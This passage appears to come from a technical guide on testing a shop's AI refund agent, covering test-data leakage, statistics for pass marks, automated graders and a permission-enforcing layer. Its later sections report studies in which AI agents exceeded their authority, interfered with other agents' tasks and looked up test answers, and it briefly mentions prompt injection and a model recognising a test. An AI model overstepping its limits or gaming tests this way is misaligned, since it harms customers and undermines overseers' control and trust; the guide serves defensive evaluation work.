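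3. Search for near duplicates. A common method counts the three-word sequences that two emails share and divides by the number of different sequences in both. "The vase arrived broken and I would like my money back" and "The vase arrived broken and I would like a refund" share 6 of 11, or 55%. A person reads the closest pairs and removes copies of the same message. Emails that two customers wrote independently should stay, even if they are similar, because real mail is repetitive. The method finds no overlap at all with "My vase was in pieces when I opened the box, please refund me".

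4. Restrict access. The developers, the retrieval software and the agent should all be unable to open the test file, and the test software should give the agent one email at a time, without the answer. The supplier of the model receives the emails whenever the test runs, so the contract should forbid training on them. Access rules do nothing about memory, and the staff who first answered these emails may recall the stranger ones when they suggest changes to the prompt.

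5. Plant marker strings. The team gives each test email an extra field that contains a unique random string, which the test software removes before the agent sees the email. A weekly search for these strings in the prompts, the retrieval index and any fine-tuning files will reveal raw copies. It will miss a copy if the developer pasted only the body of the email.

6. Keep a sealed set for the release decision. The team seals 1,000 of the later emails and holds the other 800 in reserve. Before each release, staff read 200 of the conversations, and if a developer then changes the prompt because of what they found, those 200 emails become tuning data. The team moves them to the tuning partition and replaces them from the reserve, which lasts for four releases. Sealing the set can't reveal a leak that happened earlier.

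7. Log every use of the sealed set, with the date, the release configuration, the person, the reason, the score and anything the developers learned from it. A pass on the second use means more than a pass on the thirtieth. The storage software should write the log, because people forget to. It will not record what somebody does with a private copy.

During the test, the team needs to guard against the agent looking up the answers. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. CAISI also suggests removing old code histories that reveal solutions and adding scoring checks that the agent cannot access. CAISI has several AI models read the logs, and found them more reliable when it told them the intended solution. It began with deliberately oversensitive reviewers and then had people remove the false alarms. A reviewer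 at the shop could flag every time the agent opened a file that it did not need for the refund.

### Paraphrases and the supplier's model

A paraphrased copy can get past all seven steps. Some software converts each email into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then looks for emails with similar lists. This finds some paraphrases, but it also flags hundreds of unrelated complaints about broken vases. The team often creates paraphrases itself. If a developer has a model write ten variations of each of 50 emails, all the variations of one email have to go into the same partition, or the test will contain reworded training data.

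Testing the agent on new mail is a better check because nobody has to recognise a copy. Each month the team takes 300 emails from the past week, has staff supply the answers and compares the agent's score on them with its score on the sealed set. If the agent scores 86% on the sealed set and 80% on the new mail, leakage could explain the drop, but so could a new product or the Christmas rush. *The benchmark leak* (2026), another post on the same blog, recommends a similar comparison, using items of equal difficulty that did not exist when the supplier collected its training data.

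*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts an extreme case of such a gap, in which GPT-4 solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, although the recent problems may also have been harder. The same paper examined 30 language models and found that the developers of only 9 had published enough information for outsiders to judge how much the training data overlapped with the test data. Most customers therefore can't check a rented model for overlap by reading its documentation.

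Marker strings in test data offer a partial check for leakage into training data. If the supplier reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to strings, an engineer can compare the marker's probability with that of random strings of the same length. A much higher probability for the marker suggests that it was in the training data. *The benchmark leak* gives a fairly optimistic assessment of this method, on the grounds that most leakage is accidental and nobody has removed the marker.

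But a marker only prevents training on test data if the people who collect the training data look for it. BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, contains such a marker, but researchers found that GPT-4's base model had still memorised several of its tasks, according to *The Watermark Your Eval Set Still Needed Even Though You Swore*. The shop's emails have never been public, which protects them better than a marker would.

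### Guidance and tests from NIST

CAISI published a draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) built on the draft in its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

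The network advises evaluators to consider the risk of contamination (leakage) when they choose a benchmark. They can reduce the risk by keeping the questions, the answers or both private. The network also warns that a system may score too high if its developers trained it on a benchmark's format, even if they did not train it on the questions. At the shop, this could happen if every tuning and test email followed one template that real customers do not use. Evaluators who adjust a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guide covers existing benchmarks but not how to build new ones, so a company that tests on its own emails needs a more detailed procedure.

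Another way to keep test data unseen is to have an outside body hold it. NIST's AITE programme, set up in July, does this (NIST, 2026). An organisation gives NIST a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and developers submit models for NIST to test on that data. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material. NIST publishes the scores with a measure of their uncertainty.

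The programme is still small. It started with three tests and one model's results, and NIST plans to add very few tests in the first phase. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST cautions against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. The programme doesn't yet help anyone judge a refund agent, but the shop can copy the arrangement by having an outside tester hold the sealed emails, run each release configuration on them and return only the score.

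### Keeping one customer's data from another

In a system that serves many people, data separation also means keeping one customer's data from reaching another while the system runs. Loading old emails into the retrieval index can break both kinds of separation, by giving the agent access to test answers and by leading it to include customer A's address in a reply to customer B.

To test this, the tester creates two invented customers, A and B, in the closed copy of the shop's systems. A's order has a delivery note with a marker string and a detail that appears in no other order, such as a turquoise birdcage left with a neighbour. The tester then tries to get at the note as B. The detail lets the tester recognise a leak even if the agent paraphrases the note and leaves out the string.

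The tester first asks about the order as A. If the agent can't find the note even for its owner, a clean result for B would mean nothing. Then the tester writes as B, with at least one test for each place where data can cross:

| Where data can cross | How it happens | What the tester does as B |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | The tool accepts any order number that the model supplies | Asks about A's order by its number; the enforcing layer should refuse the lookup |
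| Cache, a store of earlier answers for reuse | The software files each answer under the question alone, without the customer | Asks "Where is my parcel?" in exactly the words that A used a minute earlier |
| Memory, the notes that the agent keeps between conversations | All customers share one set of notes, or a note goes into the wrong customer's set | Waits until A has mentioned the birdcage and ended the conversation, then asks what the agent remembers |
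| Retrieval index | The search covers every customer's emails | Sends an email almost identical to A's, so that A's email is the closest match |

After each message, the tester searches for the string and the birdcage in the reply, the tool results and the full text the software sent to the model. If A's note reached the model while it was answering B, the separation has failed, even if the reply did not mention the note. A tester who reads only the replies will miss this failure, and the next reply may well include the note.

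Some faults appear only when both customers write at the same moment, so the tester also runs a few hundred pairs of conversations simultaneously. To test deletion, the tester asks about A's order again as both customers after the shop has deleted it, because a copy may survive in the cache, the memory or the index.

These tests can only find leaks along the routes the tester thought of. Developers get better protection from code that limits every search and lookup to the current customer's records before any text reaches the model, and they can test that code exhaustively on a small database. An instruction in the prompt not to reveal other customers' data is no substitute, because it leaves that data in the model's context, where a prompt injection might extract it.

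All of this assumes that the system has identified the customer correctly. Someone who imitates A's email address receives A's records, and the separation tests will not detect it. The shop has to decide how much the agent may reveal to someone whose only proof of identity is an email address.

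## How many runs a test needs and where to set the pass mark

Sealing the test emails prevents leakage from affecting a score, but luck can still affect it. An agent that mishandles one email in five has an 80% chance of handling any given email correctly, so a team learns very little from one correct run. The team needs a way to work out how much 30 or 300 correct runs would prove.

### What a clean record can rule out

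Suppose the agent fails on a share p of all emails, and the team picks each test email at random. The chance that the agent handles one email correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. After n successes the team still doesn't know p, but it can rule out values so high that a clean record would have been a fluke. By convention, a fluke is a result with less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

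p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

From about 30 runs upwards, dividing 3 by n gives almost the same answer.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true failure rate were 1%, the agent would get through 300 emails without a failure about 4.9% of the time. A team that relies on the formula will therefore be too optimistic in at most about one test in 20.

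A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. The team needs 473 runs to claim a limit of 1% with one failure allowed. It has to choose between 300 and 473 runs before it starts, because adding 173 runs only after seeing a failure gives an agent that fails too often a second chance to pass.

The formula also assumes that the test emails resemble those the agent will handle later, so 300 clean runs on emails about late parcels are no evidence of how it will handle emails about gift cards. The team doesn't need the formula for the amount check in the enforcing layer, because the developers test that check on every amount.

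### At least once or every time

Suppose the agent gets a certain kind of request right 92% of the time. If eight customers send that request, the chance that it gets all eight right is 0.92^8, or 51%, and the chance that it gets at least one right is almost 100%. Published results use both measures, under confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, proposed pass^k for work that requires consistency.

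To estimate pass^k, the team runs each email more than k times and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. If the agent is right in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. The team calculates this for each email and then averages the results. Using the overall success rate instead can give the wrong answer, because two agents with the same rate can have different pass^k values. An agent that always succeeds on 90 emails and always fails on 10 has a pass^8 of 90%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time on every email has a pass^8 of 43%.

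The gap between the two measures is still large for recent models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the stricter measure, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs (58.31%) but second on all 20 (46.89%).

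Astra's two figures also imply that it must succeed almost every time on many tasks and fail often on others. If its chance of success had been 58% on every task, it would have succeeded every time in only about one in 50,000 sets of 20 runs. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in 2024. It succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run and on 25% in all eight runs, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). A 61% chance on every task would have produced about 2% in all eight.

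*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each task in one group of analytical tasks. Eleven of them had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts.

The right measure depends on what happens to each output:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Staff pick the best of five draft replies | At least one good draft in five |
| A customer gets the right decision | Success rate on a single run |
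| A customer who asks three times gets the right answer each time | Success in all three runs |
| The agent never reveals another customer's address | No failure in any run, with the upper limit |

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so attack tests also record whether any attempt succeeds. The chance of an accidental failure also grows with the number of tasks. An agent that handles 1,000 emails a week, with a 0.1% chance of failing on each, has a 63% chance of at least one failure in any given week.

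### Ten runs of one email are not ten emails

Each night the team runs 300 emails five times each, which gives 1,500 results. Suppose the agent always gets the same 270 emails right and the same 30 wrong, for a score of 90%. The four extra runs of each email add no information, so the margin of error should be based on 300 cases, which makes it about 3.4 percentage points either way. Treating the results as 1,500 separate cases would understate it at about 1.5 points.

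Tests with no failures have the same problem. If the team runs 30 emails ten times each and sees no failures, it has 300 successful runs but has tested only 30 emails. The team can rule out that the agent consistently fails on more than 9.5% of emails, but not that it consistently fails on 2% of them.

The remedy in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is to average the runs of each email first and then calculate the margin from those averages. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 300 averages divided by the square root of 300, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Related emails, such as several from one customer or ten rewordings of one complaint, need a further correction that treats each group as a unit. In one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction tripled the standard error. Underestimating the standard error seems to be common,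 since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Repeated runs reduce the error that comes from the agent's randomness. In an example of Miller's, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For an overall score, the shop would therefore do better to spend its money on new emails than on a tenth run of old ones. The ten runs before a release are still useful because they show which emails the agent handles inconsistently.

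Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, to get steadier results. This changes the model's behaviour and can make the overall score less precise, because an email that the agent got right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right or always gets wrong. The shop should test at the temperature it will use with customers.

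### Fixed questions and the wider population

An agent that always gets the same 270 of 300 emails right is exactly 90% accurate on those emails, but its accuracy on next week's mail can only be estimated, at about 90%, give or take 3.4 points. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first figure benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. It recommends that evaluators state which one they mean, because the two need different calculations. Two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without good evidence that they differ on the wider population of questions.

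The shop needs both. After a day of edits, the developers want to know whether the agent has got worse on the same 300 emails, so only its randomness between runs matters. The release decision depends on how the agent will handle emails from future customers, so the choice of test emails matters as well.

A simple average of all answers, with the usual margin of error, works for generalized accuracy, though extra runs of each question can make the estimate more precise. For benchmark accuracy, that margin is too wide because it includes uncertainty about the choice of questions, which are fixed. NIST compares simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. A typical model of this kind assigns each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a right answer. For example, an agent with a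 90% chance on an average email might have a 55% chance on a hard one. The method treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider population, so it can be used to estimate accuracy on questions outside the test.

NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods, but had narrower margins of error. The method also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on logic problems. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more between questions. At the shop, a result like the one for tables would favour sending certain kinds of email to staff.

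The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions that the evaluator has to check, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution. The shop can manage without a mixed model when it compares only two versions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that, for two versions, a related type of mixed model gives the same estimates as Miller's simpler formulas. Neither method helps if next week's mail is unlike the test emails.

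### Comparing the old version with the new

When two versions answer the same emails, comparing them one email at a time cancels out much of the variation, because a hard email is usually hard for both. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 emails right and the new one gets 920. If the team ignores the overlap and treats these as two separate tests, the improvement is 2 points with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it could be luck.

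Suppose the new version corrects 35 of the old mistakes and makes 15 new ones, while the other 950 emails have the same result under both versions. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, and the 95% range for the improvement is 0.6 to 3.4 points. The same data now give fairly good evidence that the new version is better. If the team has several runs of each email, it subtracts each email's average under the old version from its average under the new one and calculates the margin of error from those differences.

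Somebody should also read the 15 new mistakes. If 12 of them involve gift cards, the new version has a specific fault that the better total hides. Some of the 15 may be random, and running the old version twice shows how many decisions change even when the agent stays the same. This check is worth doing because *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

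Often the team only needs to know that a change did no harm. A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show this, because a small test can miss a large drop. The team should decide in advance how large a drop it could accept, such as 1 point, and release the new version only if the whole 95% range for the change in score lies above −1. On 100 emails with the same rate of changed decisions, the margin would be about 4.4 points, so even two identical scores would not rule out a drop of more than 1 point.

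Comparing more than two versions creates more chances of a false result. Mandujano Reyes compared six models, which form 15 pairs, on 1,497 questions. Even if all six models were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce 0.75 false differences on average. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. A team testing five new prompts against the old one would then use a 1% threshold for each comparison.

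### Setting the pass mark before the results

The shop requires 95% of decisions to be right, and the cost of mistakes can be used to check whether that pass mark is sensible. Suppose the agent saves $3 in staff time on each email, after model fees. A wrong payment costs the shop $70 on average, and a wrong refusal costs $50 in complaints and lost custom. If the two mistakes are equally common, the average cost is $60. The agent breaks even when it gets 5% of emails wrong, because 5% of $60 is $3. If wrong decisions cost $150 each, the pass mark would be 98%.

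The agent's true accuracy has to exceed 95%, so its test score must be higher than that to allow for luck. With one run of each of 1,000 emails, the agent needs at least 962 right decisions before the team can claim 95% accuracy at 95% confidence. With 300 emails it needs 292, or 97.3%. An agent with a true accuracy of 96% would pass the 1,000-email test only about 40% of the time, while one with 97% would pass about 94% of the time. If the team expects its agent's true accuracy to be only slightly above 95%, it needs more emails or has to accept that it will sometimes reject a good version.

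An average cost is the wrong basis for setting the pass mark for rare, serious failures. Princeton University's comment recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average, so the shop sets a separate mark for each kind of serious failure. Suppose it will accept no more than one disclosure of a customer's address a year, which is one in 52,000 emails. Showing this by testing would take about 156,000 different emails without a failure, but the shop has only 6,000. NIST's outline notes that some characteristics may be "testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice". For this failure, the shop should rely on tests of the code that limits each lookup to the current customer's records.

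The pass mark can be lower where a person checks every decision. Princeton's comment suggests that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but too little for one that works alone. The lower mark is reasonable only if the person really checks. If staff approve every proposed refund within five seconds, the shop should use the mark for an agent that works alone.

Before the test, the team writes down the pass marks, the number of runs and the method of calculation, and the head of customer service signs the document. Otherwise, if the agent scores 94.6%, the team will be able to justify a pass mark of 94% after the fact. The document also covers what happens after a failure, because repeating a failed test until the agent passes defeats the test's purpose. An agent that should fail has up to a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, and up to a 23% chance of passing at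 least one of five tests on fresh emails.

### Grading the results automatically

A release test produces 10,000 conversations, more than the shop's staff can read, but software can grade most of them by checking the final state of the test systems. After each conversation, it compares the payment records and the order database with the expected result, such as one refund of $40 to the original card and no other change. The wording of the agent's reply can't affect this check. *SEATauBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, scores agents on whether they reach the expected final state and uses a model only to judge statements in natural language.

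But the expected results have to be right. After Princeton's researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. The errors had made agents look overconfident when they were right. A final-state check also misses what the agent told the customer, so an agent that correctly refunds $40 but promises $60 in its reply would pass.

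The team can use another model to grade replies, but it should first compare that model's grades with people's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing this on a representative sample. Suppose staff read 200 replies and find 160 acceptable and 40 unacceptable. The grader accepts 152 of the 160 acceptable replies (95%) and 12 of the 40 unacceptable ones (30%), so it agrees with staff on 180 replies (90%). The team has to keep the two acceptance rates separate because overall agreement is a poor guide. If 95% of an agent's replies were acceptable, a grader that accepted every reply would agree with staff 95% of the time.

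If the true share of acceptable replies is T, the grader reports 0.95 × T + 0.30 × (1 − T):

| True share of acceptable replies | Score from the grader |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 95% | 91.8% |
| 100% | 95% |

The grader scores a bad agent too high and a good one too low. An agent whose true score is 95% would fail a pass mark of 95%, and even a perfect agent would barely pass. Differences between versions also shrink to 65% of their true size, so a real improvement of 10 points shows up as 6.5 points.

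The team can reverse the formula by subtracting 0.30 from the reported score and dividing by 0.65, which turns a reported 88% into 89.2%. This correction is uncertain because the 30% comes from only 40 bad replies and could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. That uncertainty alone puts the true score between about 86% and 91%. Staff can narrow the range by grading more bad replies. The grader's misses also raise the upper limit on the failure rate when it reports no failures. If it overlooks 30% of failures and reports none in 300 runs, the limit is about 1.4% instead of 1%.

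The correction works only while the grader keeps making the same mistakes. If it gives long replies higher scores and the new prompt produces longer ones, the score will rise even if customers are no better off. The team should have staff grade a new sample whenever the agent or the grader changes, without telling them which version wrote each reply. For rare and serious failures, the grader is more useful for choosing which replies staff should read. If it flags 5% of good replies, staff will have about 50 false alarms to read per 1,000 replies, which takes far less time than reading them all.

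### The steps of NIST AI 800-2

CAISI's draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, puts much of this work in order. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently evaluate AI systems. Princeton's comment goes through its practices, which fall into three stages:

1. Define the objective and select benchmarks that meet it. The evaluator decides, for instance, whether average or worst-case behaviour matters, and considers whether the model may have seen the questions.
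2. Design the test procedure, run it, track the results and look for bugs. The design has to balance comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost and the effort to get the best performance from each model. It also fixes the number of runs per question.
3. Analyse the results with a statement of uncertainty, share the details and data, and limit the claims to what the test supports. The analysis covers randomness in the model's answers as well as variation from the choice of questions.

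The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, which is sound advice for an agent that pays out money. The draft lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice, but the researchers want NIST to make it a precondition for any serious evaluation of an agent's safety.

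No final version of AI 800-2 appears to have come out by late November 2026. The international network's July guide still cites the draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's newest draft on 24 November, but that draft covers a different topic, how much AI improves what people can do. It is numbered SP 2400-801, so a final AI 800-2 may also appear under a new number.

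## Testing the limits on what the system may do

An agent that passes its release test at 95% still makes some wrong decisions, and the limits on its actions determine how much harm they can do. The team tests those limits separately from decision quality, starting by listing everything the agent may do.

### The permission table

Each row of the table names an action and the conditions under which the enforcing layer allows it. The layer refuses any request that no row allows.

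| Action | Arguments | Identity | System state | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email | One message | Refund agent, valid credential | The message is in the refund inbox | None |
| Look up an order | Order number | Refund agent, acting for one customer | The order belongs to that customer | None |
| Issue a refund up to the limit | Order number; amount in US dollars, at least $0.01 | As above | With this payment, refunds on the order total at most $200.00 and no more than the price paid | None |
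| Issue a refund above the limit | As above | As above | With this payment, refunds total $200.01 to $1,000.00 and no more than the price paid | An unused staff approval for this order and this amount |
| Pass a case to staff | Order number, amount, reason | As above | The order belongs to that customer | None |
| Send a reply | Text | As above | The reply goes to the address that sent the email | None |

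The team left the payout account out of the arguments so that the model can't name a different one. The payment service reads the account from the order instead. The layer also blocks changes to payout accounts, because no row covers them. A list of forbidden actions would be weaker, because it would allow any new tool by default. If a developer gave the agent a tool for issuing gift cards, the agent could use it freely until someone added it to the list.

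The team also found a gap in the specification while filling in the state column. None of the three testable statements prohibited the agent from refunding $150 on a $40 order, so the team added the price paid as a second limit on refunds.

The identity column only works if the agent has its own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell who did what. If the refund agent used a manager's login, the payment service would treat the agent's requests as hers and might apply her higher limit.

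### Calling the enforcing layer directly

The enforcing layer is ordinary software, so the tester can test it without the model. A small program sends requests directly to the layer in the format that the agent's software uses, and if the layer allows even one forbidden payment, the release is blocked. Testing through the model would be much weaker, because if the model declined every request for $5,000, the test wouldn't show whether the layer would block one.

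After each call, the tester checks the payment records as well as the layer's response, because a faulty layer could report a refusal after sending the money. A refusal should also leave everything as it was. If a refused refund of $300 still counted towards the order's refund total, the customer's next valid request would fail.

The tester also tries to get around the layer by calling the payment service directly with the agent's credential. The service should reject the call. Then the tester switches off the order database so that the layer can't look up earlier refunds. The layer should refuse all refunds until the database is back. Developers sometimes let a request through when a check can't finish, because they don't want customers to wait.

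### Boundary cases

Programmers often make mistakes at the exact value of a limit, for example by writing "less than 200" when the policy is "up to 200". The requests below all concern one customer's $1,200 order, with no earlier refunds unless listed in the table.

| Request | Correct result | Fault that the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $199.99 | Pays | The limit is set too low |
| $200.00 | Pays | The code excludes the limit itself |
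| $200.01 without approval | Refuses | The code rounds to whole dollars before checking |
| $1,000.01 with approval | Refuses | An approval switches off the upper limit |
| $0.00 | Refuses | The system marks the order as refunded, so a real refund later fails |
| −$100.00 | Refuses | The running total falls and makes room for more refunds |
| 190 euros | Refuses | The layer compares 190 with 200 and ignores the currency |
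| Four refunds of $60.00 | Pays three, refuses the fourth without approval | The layer checks each amount separately |
| $400.00 with an approval for another order | Refuses | The layer checks only that an approval exists |
| $50.00 with an expired credential | Refuses | The layer checks the credential only when the agent starts |
| A new payout account, requested through another agent | Refuses | The layer checks only the agent that makes the final call |

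The negative amount could let the agent refund too much without approval. Suppose the customer has already received $200 back. If the layer accepts a refund of −$100 and lowers the recorded total to $100, the agent can pay another $100 without approval. The euro request is over the limit at any rate above about $1.05 to the euro. The simplest rule is to accept only dollars. If the shop wants to pay in other currencies, the layer has to convert the amount itself, because a rate supplied by the model could be wrong.

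The tester sends the four refunds of $60 in one conversation, then on four different days, then all at once. A layer that totals refunds only within the current conversation will pass the first test and fail the second.

Approvals need their own tests. An approval of $400 should work once, on one order, for exactly $400. If it worked twice, the customer would receive $800, and no other check would catch the error because the total is still under the $1,000 ceiling. Tests should also cover payments made while an approval is pending. If the agent automatically pays $150 while a staff member is still considering the $400, paying both would bring the total to $550. The approver never saw that total, so the layer should require a new approval.

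To test the expired credential, the tester sends one request after the expiry time and queues another beforehand so that it is still waiting when the credential expires. The tester also copies a valid credential to a different computer and tries it there. NIST points out that anyone who has an ordinary access token can use it, and that agents' tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen token, and proof of possession ties the token to a secret key that the thief would also need.

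The last row of the table involves a second agent. Suppose the accounts department has an agent that may correct payout accounts when a bank returns a payment. The refund agent can't change an account, but it can ask the accounts agent to. If the layer checks only the accounts agent's permissions, it allows the change. Security engineers would call the accounts agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its wider rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. To prevent this, the software should pass the original requester's identity along with the task, and the layer should allow only what both agents may do. The tester repeats every forbidden action through every agent that the refund agent can contact.

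### Covering combinations

Direct calls to the layer are so cheap that the team can test many combinations without choosing among them. Suppose the tester uses:

- five amounts ($199.99, $200.00, $200.01, $1,000.00 and $1,000.01);
- two currencies, dollars and euros;
- three credentials (valid, expired and another agent's);
- five states of approval (none, matching, for another order, for another amount and already used);
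- three totals of earlier refunds ($0, $60 and $200);
- two owners of the order, the customer and someone else.

That makes 900 combinations, which a computer can run in minutes at most. Working out the right answer to each takes more effort. The tester writes the permission table as a separate program and investigates every disagreement between it and the layer. For instance, a payment of $199.99 needs no approval, but the request might arrive with an approval for another order. The table allows the payment, while the developer may have written code that refuses it.

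Each email that goes through the model costs 4 cents, so for these tests the team has to choose among the 720 combinations in its test plan. In pairwise testing, the team picks emails so that every pair of values, such as a gift card and a late return, appears together in at least one email. The six reasons and five payment methods make 30 pairs, so the team needs at least 30 emails, and about 30 can cover all the other pairs too. Running each email ten times costs $12.

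Pairwise testing can miss a fault that depends on three values at once. A list of 30 test emails covers at most 30 of the 120 combinations of refund range, reason and payment method. If mistakes involving these three variables would be expensive, the team tests all 120 combinations and uses pairwise testing for the other variables.

### Measuring how often the model asks for forbidden actions

The team measures how often the model requests forbidden actions over many runs. The team writes 200 emails in which a forbidden action would please the customer, such as one from a woman who is owed $260 and begs not to wait for approval. It runs each email ten times in the closed test copy and counts the conversations with at least one forbidden request. Suppose there are 46 in 2,000, or 2.3%, and 40 of them come from four emails, all mentioning a staff member's promise. The developer then knows to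 fix how the prompt handles such promises.

The team keeps this figure separate from the rate on ordinary mail, which is probably much lower. It also checks what the agent does after a refusal. Passing the case to staff is fine, but if the agent keeps trying with smaller amounts, it will probably find any gap in the layer eventually.

A low rate of forbidden requests can't replace enforcement. If the model makes a forbidden request in 0.3% of ordinary conversations and handles 1,000 emails a week, it will make about three such requests a week, or 156 a year. Even a test of 300 emails with no forbidden requests would only rule out rates above 1%.

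The rate can also change sharply when the permissions stay the same. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) put two agents on a simulated software release system. Written instructions assigned each agent one release, but the system let either agent cancel the other's work. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for their reward, whether a list of options included interfering with the other agent, and whether the agents saw the payoff for interfering. Kanchi tested three models on all eight combinations, with 52 runs of each.

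No model interfered when the list left out the option to interfere, although the tool for it was still available. When the agents competed and the list included both the option and its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. A team that tested only without the option listed would have reported a rate of zero, which might not have held after a small change to the list. In an earlier experiment, however, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs without the option listed.

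Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of their 100 combined runs, though Kanchi cautions that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the test. The models mostly gave harm and fairness as their reasons, not the limits of their assignment. A model that holds back for those reasons might see nothing wrong with giving a disappointed customer an extra $50.

### How often agents exceed their authority

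Two larger studies measured how often agents overstep when nothing stops them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as overstepping even if it does no damage. In one example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

Researchers collected 44 documented cases of this kind and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has a contract that specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions are forbidden. The test environment does not block the forbidden actions, so researchers can observe them, but the agent can always complete the task without them. The study covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

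Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). The agent program running the model could matter more. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the three programs and 18.9% in the third, which is another reason to test the whole release configuration.

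In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressure led to overstepping in 23.5% of runs, and planted malicious instructions led to it in 17.6%. A shop that tests only with hostile emails would therefore miss many of the failures that friendly customers can cause. Attacks may still be a serious problem, since the result depends on which attacks the researchers tried.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found much higher rates with a different design. Each of their 648 tasks has a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that breaks the limits. In one, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact details it needs, but it could search a manager's mailbox for more. The study covers 13 models and 25,207 runs. The models that completed at least 90% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, broke the limits in 43% to 61% of runs,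 most often by collecting more data than the task required. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded within the limits, so breaking them was generally unnecessary.

The studies are evidence that capable models often exceed limits that nothing enforces, but neither figure predicts how often a refund agent will do so. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already exceeded their authority. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, and accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs included a forbidden shortcut. This filter may partly explain why Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used for the trials, later had the highest rate. Human reviewers checked 20 tasks and judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them.

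### Harm from permitted actions

Kanchi also tested enforcement in a simulated queue of security incidents, where two agents needed the same slot to meet their deadlines. Without enforcement, the agents interfered with each other's incidents in 27 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5, 24 with DeepSeek and 3 with GLM-5. An enforcing layer reduced all three counts to zero, which was certain in advance because the layer refused exactly the actions that the experiment counted. Its effect on missed deadlines is more informative. Without the layer, the other agent missed its deadline in 15 runs with Sonnet and 14 with DeepSeek, but it never missed one with the layer in place.

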